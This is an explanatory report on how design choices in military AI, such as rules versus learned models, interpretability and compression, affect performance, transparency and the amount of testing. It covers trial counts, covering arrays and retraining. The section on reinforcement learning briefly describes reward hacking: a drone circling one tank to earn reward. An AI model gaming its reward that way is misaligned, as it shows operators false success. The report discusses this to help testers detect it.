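# Trade-offs between performance, transparency and testability in the design of military AI

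## What do performance, transparency and testability mean in a defence system?

An AI-enabled system is a machine or program, such as a drone or a command tool, in which AI carries out at least one function. The designers of a military system decide early whether that function will run on written rules or on a model that has learned from data, which kind of model to use, what to build around it and what the system will record. Those decisions affect three things that defence buyers want together. Performance is how well the system does its job. Transparency is how much people outside the development team can find out about its design, data and decisions. Testability is how far testers can control its inputs, observe its behaviour and check its requirements at a feasible cost. Improving one often worsens another, and by the time trials reveal this, the design may be expensive to change.

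Engineers building a reconnaissance drone that has to pick out tanks in camera images could write the recogniser as rules that find the outlines in the frame, keep those with the proportions of a vehicle, and look for a turret and a row of road wheels. This is procedural AI, ordinary program code that follows rules people wrote. Or they could use machine learning, collecting many thousands of labelled images and training a neural network on them by adjusting its numerical parameters step by step until its answers match the labels. The result is called a learned model. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), guidance for government test teams, computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem.

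For testing, the department regards procedural AI as "just software" that standard methods can handle, and it attributes almost all of the new difficulties to machine learning. Engineers still choose neural networks for vision because they work better. The US National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) recounts that vision researchers were unenthusiastic about neural networks, which behaved like "black boxes", until one called AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep networks have dominated the field since, although their opacity still draws complaints.

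### Performance

The drone's buyers could mean at least four things by performance. Average accuracy is the share of test images the recogniser labels correctly. Worst-case behaviour is how badly it does in the conditions that suit it least. Speed depends partly on how much computing hardware, electrical power and cooling the drone can carry. Mission outcome is whether a patrol with the drone finds the tanks it is looking for.

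Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can favour different designs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone will fly over ten kinds of terrain, each equally often. Recogniser A is right 99 per cent of the time over nine of them and 40 per cent of the time over snow. Recogniser B is right 92 per cent of the time everywhere. A has the better average, 93.1 per cent against 92, but its worst case is 52 points lower. A buyer who ranks bids by average accuracy will choose A, even though B would be better for a brigade that deploys to the Arctic.

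Training tends to produce designs like A. If p(x) is how often an input x occurs and L(x) is the size of the model's error on it, the average error is the sum of p(x) × L(x) over all inputs, and the worst-case error is the largest L(x). Developers usually train a model to make the average small. A rare input adds little to that average even when the error on it is large, so training does little to correct the error. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, optimising average or peak behaviour can make the outliers worse. Developers can instead use robust optimisation techniques to avoid extreme errors, if they accept a somewhat larger average error.

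Physical systems also perform badly under some conditions, but engineers mostly know which ones. Aircraft behaviour changes abruptly near Mach 1, and two-way voice communication degrades sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where the equivalent points are. Very small changes in an input can produce a sharply different output, which the department calls brittleness, and the failures may be scattered across the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Testers therefore usually need different methods to measure average and worst-case performance.

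Even the average is less reliable than it looks. Cummings's *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) cites a survey of ten major datasets in which Northcutt and colleagues found an average label error rate of 3.4 per cent. With errors of that size, a gap of 1.1 points between two recognisers may be weak evidence of which is better.

The mission outcome can differ from what all the model's own scores suggest. The department gives the example of a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical agents. If the contract rewards a high probability of detection, training will penalise missed attacks heavily and the false alarm rate will climb, possibly until troops can no longer use the device. Penalising false alarms as well helps only if the relative weights of false alarms and missed attacks match what commanders would accept, which developers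 generally cannot work out for themselves.

### Transparency

People use several words for transparency interchangeably. The Department of Defense uses "visibility" to mean access to information about how a model reaches its outputs, ideally enough for people outside the development team to understand what causes those outputs and when to trust them. This information matters to testers because they can often test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If every tank in a trial stood on churned mud, a network that had learned to detect mud could score as well as one that had learned to detect tanks.

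There are two ways to make a model's reasoning visible. An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its reasoning directly, as with a short decision tree that checks length, then height, then heat. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards by a separate method, such as one that marks the pixels with the most influence on an answer. A person reading the tree sees the computation itself, while the pixel map is only an approximation of the model's computation and may be wrong. "Explainable AI" is often used loosely for both, although the department uses it mainly for methods that help people understand a machine-learning model's outputs.

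Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a model came to behave as it does. The usual evidence is a data card, which records where the training data came from and how the developers processed it, and a model card, which records what the model is for and its known faults. A model can have either traceability or visibility without the other. A developer may archive every training image and every version of a network while nobody can tell why it labelled a particular frame "tank". If an engineer finds a ten-line decision tree on an old server with no record of the data behind it, the tree is fully interpretable but untraceable.

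Traceability is also American policy. The defence department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and its deputy secretary reaffirmed them in a memorandum of May 2021. Under them AI must be:

- responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI;
- equitable: the department works to minimise unwanted bias;
- traceable;
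- reliable: each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life;
- governable: people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

The Department of Defense guidebook lists only four of these principles and omits "equitable", though its glossary includes avoiding unwanted bias among the principles. The traceability principle is that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". It also covers auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

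The word "appropriate" in that sentence sets no level of understanding, and nothing there requires an interpretable model. A team with a black-box network and excellent records could argue that it complies. The department accepts that operators will need different levels of understanding for different uses, and that there are no well-established metrics for the principles. Programme staff therefore have to turn the principles into something they can check.

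### Testability

Testability is much older than modern AI. *Formal Specification of Testability Metrics in IEEE P1522* traces it to a US defence initiative to make complex weapons easier to diagnose and repair. At first this meant putting enough test points, where a technician can attach a probe, in the right spots. Engineers later recognised that the whole design had to make testing easier, and testability became a characteristic of the design.

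The Department of Defense's *Testability Program for Electronic Systems and Equipments* (1985), better known as MIL-STD-2165, allowed contracts to require testability. The standard defines testability as how far a unit supports the detection and isolation of faults "in a confident, timely and cost-effective manner". Its model specification calls for test points for "the measurement or stimulus of internal circuit nodes". Engineers still divide testability into these two parts. Controllability is how readily a tester can put the system into a chosen state (stimulus), and observability is how much of what then happens the tester can see (measurement).

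Much of the standard concerns built-in test, the circuits and software that equipment uses to check itself. By shortening repairs, built-in test can raise inherent availability, the share of time that equipment is ready for use. Inherent availability equals the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair. A radar that fails every 100 hours and takes five hours to repair is available about 95 per cent of the time. If built-in test identifies the broken part and cuts the repair to two hours, availability rises to about 98 per cent.

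Klion, an engineer at the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, estimated that built-in test costs as much to design and buy as equally complex parts of the equipment itself (Klion (1985), in *A Rationale and Approach for Defining and Structuring Testability Requirements*). In a complex system, he thought, automatic isolation to a single failed unit generally becomes too expensive if the buyer demands it for much more than 90 per cent of failures. False alarms were another burden, because technicians removed working parts and the repair shop then found nothing wrong with them. MIL-STD-2165 therefore provides for limits on the false alarm rate, and on the size, weight, power, memory and test time that built-in test may use. Finding tolerances that catch real faults without too many false alarms usually required considerable test time.

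Two other points in these documents resemble points in the present debate about AI. Klion complained that "90 per cent of faults detected" was ambiguous because it could mean 90 per cent of all possible failures or 90 per cent of the failures expected in service. A test that meets the second target can miss every rare fault, which is another example of the gap between average and worst case. The guidance attached to MIL-STD-2165 tells the testability manager to work with the designers from the outset on the balance between performance, cost and supportability, because criticism after the design is finished risks large costs and delays. The Department of Defense replaced the revised standard with its *Testability Handbook for Systems and Equipments* (1995). Military handbooks generally offer guidance, whereas a standard can bind a contractor.

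The old method only partly applies to neural networks. It starts from a list of the ways each component can fail and scores a test by the fraction of those failures it catches. When a neural network misclassifies a bus as a tank, no component has failed. Nobody can list all of a network's possible errors in advance, so testers can't calculate what fraction their tests would catch.

Controllability is also harder to achieve. Two flights over the same tank on the same afternoon produce slightly different pixels, which may be enough to change a brittle model's output. The Department of Defense concludes that testers may be unable to reproduce test conditions exactly at the level of the model's input. Observability depends on instrumentation, the built-in means of recording a system's inputs, internal states and outputs. Developers often remove it before fielding, and keeping it adds weight and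 requires more power and cooling, much as built-in test did in 1985.

The department therefore demands that anyone who writes requirements for an AI-enabled system make sure that each one is not only testable in principle, which is no longer enough, but can also be evaluated in practice through a viable programme of tests. A requirement of "no more than one false identification in a million sightings", for example, is clear and could in principle be tested by counting, but no test range can stage a million sightings of tanks. A design's test burden is the trials, time, money and facilities it needs before anyone can vouch for it, and this burden varies with the technique the designers choose.

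People may be able to read a system's code and still be unable to test it fully. A rule-based recogniser with sixty yes/no conditions, all in plain code, has 2^60 possible combinations, or about 1.15 quintillion. A computer checking a million every second would need about 36,000 years to test them all. By contrast, if an opaque network processes an image in ten milliseconds, testers can run a million simulated images through it in under three hours, with full control of every input and a record of every output.

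Readable rules can make testing easier by letting testers find structure. If the sixty conditions fall into six groups of ten that never interact, 6,144 cases cover everything. The million simulated runs, however, show only how the network handles simulated images. Networks can respond to fine detail in data that people and conventional software ignore, so a simulation good enough for testing older software may give misleading results for a network. Transparency can therefore reduce the amount of testing needed, but a transparent system may still need a lot, and testers can still run many tests on an opaque one.

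Testability is one of the general qualities that systems engineers call "ilities", along with reliability, usability and maintainability. Cummings argues that embedded AI changes this set, and she lists eleven new or modified ilities. Usability now includes making the AI's limits very clear to its users. Suitability has to cover concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct outputs shifts over time. For example, a system working from old images may label a school as a weapons facility. Sustainability requires people whose job is to maintain data and models, a workforce she thinks barely exists.

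Two items on the list are entirely new. Auditability is the need to document and assess the data and models behind a system so that bias and drift can be detected, and it overlaps heavily with traceability. Passive vulnerability is exposure to attackers who alter the surroundings without touching the software. Cummings gives the example of a strip of tape on a speed-limit sign, which led a Tesla to read 35 miles per hour as 85. A camouflage net or a painted panel might mislead a tank recogniser in the same way.

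### Trials, the plan for use, and assurance

Test and evaluation means running trials and judging what all the evidence shows. American practice divides it into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing helps engineers build the system and checks it against its technical specification. Operational testing measures whether representative users can accomplish the mission with it in conditions as close as possible to combat. For the drone, developmental testing might mean running the recogniser on held-back images and then on flights over parked vehicles. Operational testing would give the drone to an ordinary reconnaissance unit facing an opponent who hides his tanks.

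The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Air Force has traditionally separated developmental and operational testing for aircraft. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to its designers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. The study committee judged that processes built on this clear division fail for AI. Developers retrain a learned model whenever conditions drift away from its training data, and each new version needs retesting to check that nothing has become worse. Cummings takes a similar view of staged testing and adds that it does not explicitly check for the model's blind spots.

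The retraining argument is weaker for a network that its owners freeze at delivery. Such a network fits the old sequence reasonably well, but it becomes outdated as the enemy changes vehicles and paint. The point about blind spots applies whether or not the network is frozen.

What the trials must show depends on the concept of employment, the plan for how, where and by whom a force will use the system. If an analyst checks every image that the drone flags, a false alarm takes a minute of the analyst's time, and a missed tank is the worse error. If the drone instead sends coordinates straight to an artillery battery, a false alarm could kill people in a bus mistaken for a tank. A recogniser that passes under the first plan may therefore be unacceptable under the second, even with the same code. The analyst is also part of the system being tested under the first plan, since a tired or bored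 person checks images badly.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system is fit for its intended use, and the Department of Defense calls the collected arguments for that confidence an assurance package. The package has to support the claims that the system dependably does what it should, that it dependably avoids doing harm, and that the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. How much evidence the package needs depends on who has to trust the system and how bad its failures could be.

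Reviewers could read the rule-based recogniser's code and combine what they found with ordinary software tests and flight trials. Reading the network's parameters would tell them very little, so its package would have to rely more on trials, simulation, data and model cards, and recorded behaviour. It might also need runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the network in flight and switches to a safe fallback when needed.

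## How does the choice of AI technique change the amount of testing?

The Department of Defense judges that learned models generally need more testing than procedural AI, for two reasons. Learned models are sensitive to small changes in their inputs, so testers have to sample the possible inputs more densely. They are also often coupled to the rest of the system in more complex ways, so engineers revise both the model and the system more often. Each revision needs tests of the model, its integration and how people work with it.

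The department supports this claim with reasoning but gives no counts from real programmes. It also words the claim cautiously, saying that machine learning "may be expected to require more extensive testing". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a companion volume published seven months later, complicates the comparison by warning that large, complex software can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively even without machine learning. Whether a particular learned model needs more tests than a particular set of rules depends on what the tests have to establish.

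### Counting trials

Suppose an army will accept the reconnaissance drone only if it misidentifies fewer than one vehicle in 100. Testers fly it past n vehicles, picked at random from the conditions in which it will work, and it makes no mistakes. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A drone that fails 1 per cent of the time would still get through 100 trials without a failure about 37 per cent of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence. For 95 per cent confidence, the testers want that chance to be no more than α = 0.05:

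(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest adequate number of trials:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

It takes 299 trials without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. A limit of one false identification in a million would take about three million. A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials to support the 1 per cent claim.

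The formula does not depend on how the system works. A rule-based recogniser and a neural network with a hundred million parameters both need 299 trials without a failure, provided the testers draw the trials from the conditions of use. The better performer may be easier to qualify. In an invented example, the network fails once in 1,000 sightings and the rule-based recogniser once in 200. Both meet the 1 per cent requirement, but the network has a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and the rule-based recogniser has only a 22 per cent chance. The rule-based recogniser would probably need a longer test that permits a few failures.

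The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 299 frames in about ten seconds, but 299 frames of one tank from one angle provide little more evidence than a single trial.

Even a sound result applies only to the average failure rate across the conditions of use. If a tenth of the trials take place over snow, 299 trials include about 30 there, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate over snow is below about 10 per cent. Showing that the 1 per cent limit holds in each of ten terrains takes 299 trials per terrain, or 2,990 in all. The choice of technique affects how far testers can rely on results from one terrain when they judge another.

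### Carrying results over to untested conditions

Testers of physical systems save effort with a statistical method called design of experiments. They choose a small, efficient set of test points, fit a model to the results and use it to predict how the system will behave between those points. According to the Department of Defense, this works only if the system's response is continuous and the variation at the test points limits the errors between them. Many learned models do not meet those conditions, so the method tends to make them look more predictable than they are, and it misses their worst cases.

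In a simple example, making a tank recogniser ten times as sensitive to viewing conditions multiplies the number of tests it needs by nearly 600. The recogniser gives each object a score between 0 and 1 and reports a tank whenever the score is above 0.5. Three factors vary (the drone's height, the angle of the sun and the tilt of the camera), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score changes by at most L times the largest change in any factor. If a tank scores 0.7 at a test point, the recogniser must still report it everywhere within a distance of 0.2/L. With L = 1, three values of each factor cover the whole range, which makes 27 tests. With L = 10, each factor needs 25 values, which makes 15,625 tests. For a brittle network, L may be unknown, and then no finite grid of tests is enough, although a mathematical proof can sometimes set an upper limit on L.

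Written rules can change their output just as abruptly. A rule that rejects any object shorter than 12 pixels gives different answers at 11 pixels and 12. But an engineer can read that threshold in the code, work out the altitude at which a tank appears 12 pixels tall, and fly the drone just above and just below it. Because the engineer knows where the output changes, these two tests can replace a dense grid of tests. This reduction in testing shrinks as the rules multiply and interact, so a few dozen readable rules support the department's claim well, but a million lines of tangled code may not.

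Brittleness also reduces the value of each test, because a network that passes one flight over a tank may fail the next. If it fails on 5 per cent of repeated flights, a single flight will miss the problem 95 times in 100. By the zero-failure formula, testers need 59 repeats without a failure at a test point to show that the failure rate there is below 5 per cent.

Testers also know less about which conditions affect a network. A program can react only to the quantities its code reads, and an engineer can list them. A network may rely on something nobody listed, such as a flaw in one type of camera. Random samples from real operations include such features in the right proportions, even if nobody has thought of them, but staged trials on one desert range do not. As a result, 299 flights there without a failure may reveal little about how the network would perform in Poland in November.

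### Combinations of conditions

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems lists weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and friendly forces among the factors testers have to vary. It estimates that the combinations could easily run to billions or trillions. Even ten factors with three levels each give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, which is too many to test in full.

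Combinatorial testing cuts this down by assuming that most failures come from a few factors acting together. Its main tool is the covering array, a table of trials in which every combination of levels for any two factors appears at least once. Four factors with three levels have 81 full combinations, but nine trials cover all the pairs:

| Trial | Terrain | Light | Weather | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
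| 1 | desert | noon | clear | 100 m |
| 2 | desert | dusk | rain | 300 m |
| 3 | desert | night | fog | 900 m |
| 4 | forest | noon | rain | 900 m |
| 5 | forest | dusk | fog | 100 m |
| 6 | forest | night | clear | 300 m |
| 7 | snow | noon | fog | 300 m |
| 8 | snow | dusk | clear | 900 m |
| 9 | snow | night | rain | 100 m |

Ten factors with three levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, which makes 405 combinations to cover. A known array covers them in 15 trials. The same array also works for thirteen factors, which have about 1.6 million full combinations. Covering every combination of levels for any three factors takes at least 27 trials, and for any four at least 81.

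The savings depend on the assumption about failures. No trial in the table combines snow, dusk and fog. A recogniser that fails only when all three coincide would pass all nine trials, which contain 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations. The Department of Defense lists covering arrays among the standard techniques that may not capture the range of a learned model's behaviour. Because such a model can be brittle, one pass in a given combination does not show that it will pass there again. Flying each trial in the 15-trial array 59 times would take 885 flights, and would still not show for certain how the model behaves in the combinations left out. An array also covers only the factors that people thought to include.

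Researchers have adapted the idea to compare data sets. One measure, set difference combinatorial coverage, is the share of combinations in one data set that are absent from another. Testers can use it to measure how far their test images go beyond the training images. If the two sets are too alike, a model's high test score is weak evidence of how it will perform in new conditions, and if they are too different, the model may fail without the testers learning much. The department treats such measures as research topics, so programmes have no settled pass mark to adopt.

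Testers of ordinary programs often measure coverage, the share of lines or branches their tests have run. These older measures are less useful for learned models, and *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) describes them as inadequate for machine learning. A typical vision network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every image, so a test on one photograph can run nearly every line of the network's code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next photograph.

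When no grid of test points can be dense enough, testers can search for failures instead. The department recommends adversarial testing, in which a program uses each result to choose the next input and looks for weak spots between the planned test points. The available tools need a simulation that the department has accredited, or formally approved for the purpose. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends first running large batches of cheap simulated tests on separate components. Testers then drop the conditions in which a component clearly fails or easily succeeds, and save the expensive, realistic tests for the remaining conditions. If the realistic results contradict the simulated ones, testers correct the simulation and repeat the batch.

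Using a program to search for failures can greatly reduce the number of live trials, but the results can't be used in the zero-failure formula, which assumes random inputs. Three failures among 10,000 inputs do not imply a failure rate of 0.03 per cent if the program chose those inputs to find failures. A buyer who needs both a failure rate and an account of the worst cases has to pay for both random trials and a search.

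### Supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning

Learned models also differ among themselves, mainly in what counts as a trial and how a tester recognises a failure.

The tank recogniser, trained on labelled images, is an example of supervised learning. Testing it is comparatively simple, because each labelled image that the developers keep out of training can serve as a trial. Developers typically set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data. With 10,000 labelled images, that gives at most 3,000 trials, just enough to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent if the model makes no mistakes. However, the labels must be correct. At the 3.4 per cent error rate that Cummings cites for major datasets, about 100 of the 3,000 labels would be wrong, and a perfect recogniser would appear to fail on those images.

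The data therefore needs checking as well as the model. American defence policy requires verification and validation of both throughout their life, and accreditation for each specific use. When the Department of Defense published its AI guidebook in February 2025, it had issued no official guidance on how to do this for data. Procedural AI does not require the checks on training data, though its testers still need realistic inputs.

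In unsupervised learning, a model looks for patterns in unlabelled data, for instance by sorting intercepted radar signals into groups that may come from the same type of transmitter. There may be no right answer to compare with the output, and poor groups may mean that the model is bad or that no method could separate the signals. Testers can check for stability by adding a little noise, inserting a few false readings or changing the units, none of which should alter the groups much. The amount of change that is acceptable depends on the mission. To count errors, testers need experts to identify the true source of at least a sample of the signals, so testing requires labelling that the developers avoided.

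Reinforcement learning trains a model to make a sequence of choices by rewarding it for success at the whole task. If a drone learns a search pattern this way, each trial is a complete mission. An image recogniser that takes ten milliseconds per image can process 299 images in three seconds, but 299 half-hour flights take about 150 hours, so developers and testers rely heavily on simulation. The model's choices also affect which situations it meets next, so a retrained version may fly into conditions that the earlier version never encountered.

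Testers of reinforcement learning models also have to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended job. A drone rewarded for every minute it keeps a tank in view might circle the first tank it finds and ignore the rest. The department recognises only one general measure of performance for reinforcement learning, the success rate, and a badly chosen reward can make that rate look excellent.

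The department does not rank the types of learning by how much testing they need. Supervised learning for a narrow task with good labels is probably the cheapest to test, and reinforcement learning on a physical vehicle is probably the most expensive. Large language models raise further problems because they often combine several types of learning and perform tasks they were not trained to do.

### Retesting after retraining

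The zero-failure formula applies to one fixed system. When engineers add a rule for a new type of tank, they can often trace which outputs it can affect and repeat only the relevant tests. They can reduce retesting further through code isolation, separating safety-critical software from the rest so that a change in one part cannot disturb the other. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends full testing for changes to the critical part and limited testing for the rest. How much this saves depends on an open, modular design and on spending money early to build it.

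Retraining a network can change parameters throughout it. A network that has learned to recognise the new tank may have become worse at telling an old tank from a bus, and engineers cannot rule that out by reading the parameters. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* explains that training also involves chance at several points, including the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training data. Two runs on identical data can therefore produce different models. Strictly speaking, results from trials held before retraining apply only to the earlier model.

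If the army retrains the recogniser four times a year for three years, it will have thirteen versions, counting the original, and at 299 clean trials each they will need 3,887 trials in total. Much of this testing may be cheap, because testers can run a stored collection of images through the old and new versions and examine only the cases where the answers differ. However, the collection contains no pictures of vehicles that appeared after it was compiled, and it stops being an independent test once developers start tuning the model to it. Flights and trials with human operators cost far more to repeat, so the cost of retraining depends largely on how many of those each new version needs.

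Someone has to decide whether each new version of a model needs fresh validation, and the Department of Defense leaves that judgement to those who accredit the models. It also warns that programmes will have to keep test teams, tools and facilities they might otherwise have closed after fielding.

Retesting also slows down corrections. Before the United States fields an autonomous weapon, Directive 3000.09 requires a demonstration that people can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Correcting a learned model may mean retraining it. If testing the retrained model takes six weeks, commanders must either wait at least that long or use a new version that has been tested less than the old one.

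The same problem occurs during development. Engineers usually test a model in simulation alone, then in a mixture of simulation and real hardware, then in a prototype and finally in near-production equipment. If they trace a fault to the model at the prototype stage, they may have to return to the data and training, then repeat earlier tests while others on the programme are trying to move on. The department's argument about more frequent iteration seems strongest here, because engineers may have to repeat tests even if nobody retrains the model after delivery.

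### Learning in service

Some models continue learning after delivery without human involvement. The Department of Defense calls this dynamic learning and says that it is not yet widespread. Test results for such a system describe it only as it was when tested. The department gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but it could make the vehicle avoid bare soil that it needs to cross. If twenty vehicles learn separately, they may soon differ from one another and from the system that passed the trials.

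A model that learns in service can also lose old skills. In catastrophic forgetting, new learning eventually replaces nearly everything from the original training. The danger is greatest for rare but important situations, since months of routine patrols offer no practice in them. Random trials drawn from recent operations would contain few such situations and might miss the loss. Testers therefore need to keep a set of rare cases and retest the model on them regularly. They also have to test whether the system adapts well by presenting it with a change and judging what it learns.

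A frozen model avoids this burden but becomes outdated as conditions drift. Detecting drift usually means comparing recent inputs with the development data, which requires recording equipment that the mission may not need. Written rules can also become outdated, for example when the enemy adopts a tank with a different outline. A frozen model gives testers control over timing, because they can examine one version thoroughly, use it for a year and retest when someone chooses to replace it.

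### Compression for small hardware

Engineers may also change a model between the laboratory and the aircraft. A network with 100 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, takes up 400 megabytes. A small drone may lack the memory, electrical power or cooling to run it quickly. Engineers can compress the network to 100 megabytes by storing each parameter in 8 bits. They can also remove parameters that seem to matter little, or train a smaller network to imitate the large one.

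All three methods produce a different model, and average accuracy may hide the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 10,000 images, a compressed recogniser gets 80 wrong that the original got right, and 70 right that the original got wrong. Accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, although 150 results have changed. If most of the 80 new errors involve tanks in snow, the compressed version may be useless in the Arctic. Testers can find such errors by comparing the two versions image by image, as they would after retraining.

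The Department of Defense warns that simulations risk missing important failure modes unless they run the actual software on the intended operating system and processors. By that standard, testing the full-sized network on a laboratory computer cannot replace testing the compressed one. Testers also need to check timing, since a correct answer is of little use if it arrives after the drone has flown past the tank. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends checking this with processor-in-the-loop testing, in which the software runs on the real onboard computer while a simulation supplies its inputs in real time.

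Programme staff can avoid paying for the same tests twice by choosing the onboard computer before the main trials and testing the version of the model that will fly. If they choose the computer later, or switch to a smaller one during the trials, they need to test the model again after compressing it to fit, even though the training data is unchanged.

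## Does an interpretable model have to perform worse?

If testers could read a learned model, they could find where its output changes and concentrate their tests there, as they can with a written rule. Buyers would have little reason to accept an opaque model if an interpretable one did the job equally well. Researchers disagree about how often one does, largely because they have different kinds of data in mind. Interpretable models often match opaque ones, or come close, on tables of meaningful measurements. The gap has been harder to close on images and other raw sensor data, and there is less evidence that anyone has done so.

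### The case for a trade-off

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched its Explainable AI programme in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes "an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, in which the methods that perform best, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are often the least accurate. A chart in the paper shows this pattern, with other techniques in between. Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea and does not plot measurements.

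They reason from the history of the field. Early AI systems worked by logical inference and could print a trace of their steps, but they were too brittle for the real world. Newer methods perform well because they build their own internal representations, which people cannot read.

DARPA did not regard the trade-off between performance and explainability as fixed. It paid 11 teams to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high. Some teams modified deep networks to learn more explainable features. Others worked on models with a more readable structure, or on post-hoc explanations.

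*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 briefing to the National Academies by the programme's manager, Turek, describes a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, that compares the evidence behind a network's decision with the evidence it relied on in training. The technique raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent in distinguishing aircraft variants, and from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent in identifying bird species. Explanation methods can therefore improve performance. But the classifier was still an opaque deep network, so the result does not show that an interpretable model could match it. Turek's slides also included the old chart, still labelled "notional".

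### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, points out that the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She considers it a myth that a trade-off *necessarily* exists. She argues that when data comes as a table of meaningful features and analysts have prepared it properly, complex and simple models often show no significant difference in accuracy.

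One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and which needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences had rates of correct and false predictions similar to those of COMPAS. The short list is also less prone to clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of 130-item forms will contain at least one error. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so the example is weaker evidence about machine learning than it first appears.

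Her other cases involve learned models. In 2018 the company FICO ran a credit-scoring contest that asked for a black box with an explanation attached. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and one won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading its models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting them. The most accurate models at the end were sparse and used meaningful features.

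Rudin also offers a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Let L(f) be the error of a model f, and let L* be the error of the best model anyone has found. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains every model that is almost as good:

L(f) ≤ L* + ε

A limited amount of data rarely singles out one model, so many models with different internal workings may come within ε of the best accuracy, where ε is the loss the user would tolerate. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains some that a simple model can approximate closely. As evidence, she notes that neural networks, random forests and other quite different methods often get similar scores on the same data. She does not claim to have proved that a simple, accurate model exists for any particular task. Even if one does, finding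 it may take a lot of computing and expert effort.

The value of ε matters a great deal to testers. The two invented recognisers in the 299-trial example differed in accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, which many researchers would call a tie, but one was more than three times as likely to pass. Models in the same Rashomon set can also fail on different inputs. Test results for an opaque model therefore can't replace tests of the readable model used in its place.

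### Tables of features

Three designs show what "readable" means for tabular data. The simplest is a sparse rule list, a short chain of if-then statements that an algorithm selects from the data. CORELS, the algorithm that produced Rudin's three rules, looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The designer chooses λ, the increase in error they will accept to remove one rule. With λ = 0.01, a five-rule list that is wrong 6 per cent of the time scores 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11. A three-rule list that is wrong 7.5 per cent of the time scores 0.075 + 0.03 = 0.105, so the algorithm selects it for its lower score. The designer has traded 1.5 percentage points of accuracy for two fewer rules. Rudin argues that much of this trading is unnecessary, because older algorithms could use 200 conditions where five would have given the same accuracy. CORELS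 found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute.

A scoring system adds up whole-number points, like the checklists doctors use to assess a patient's risk. The RiskSLIM algorithm chooses points between −10 and 10 and sets most of them to zero. In Rudin's example, also about rearrest, a person gains a point for having at least two prior arrests and loses one for being 40 or older, and three other rules work the same way. A total score of s corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s)), so a score of 1 means a 50 per cent risk and a score of 3 means 88 per cent. A tester can work out every possible output on one sheet of paper.

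Additive models are more flexible. They predict with a sum of separate curves, one for each feature:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

The curves, which a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website calls shape functions, can take whatever shape fits the data. An engineer predicting gearbox failures could plot the curve for oil temperature and see at once whether the predicted risk fell as the oil got hotter, which would suggest bad data.

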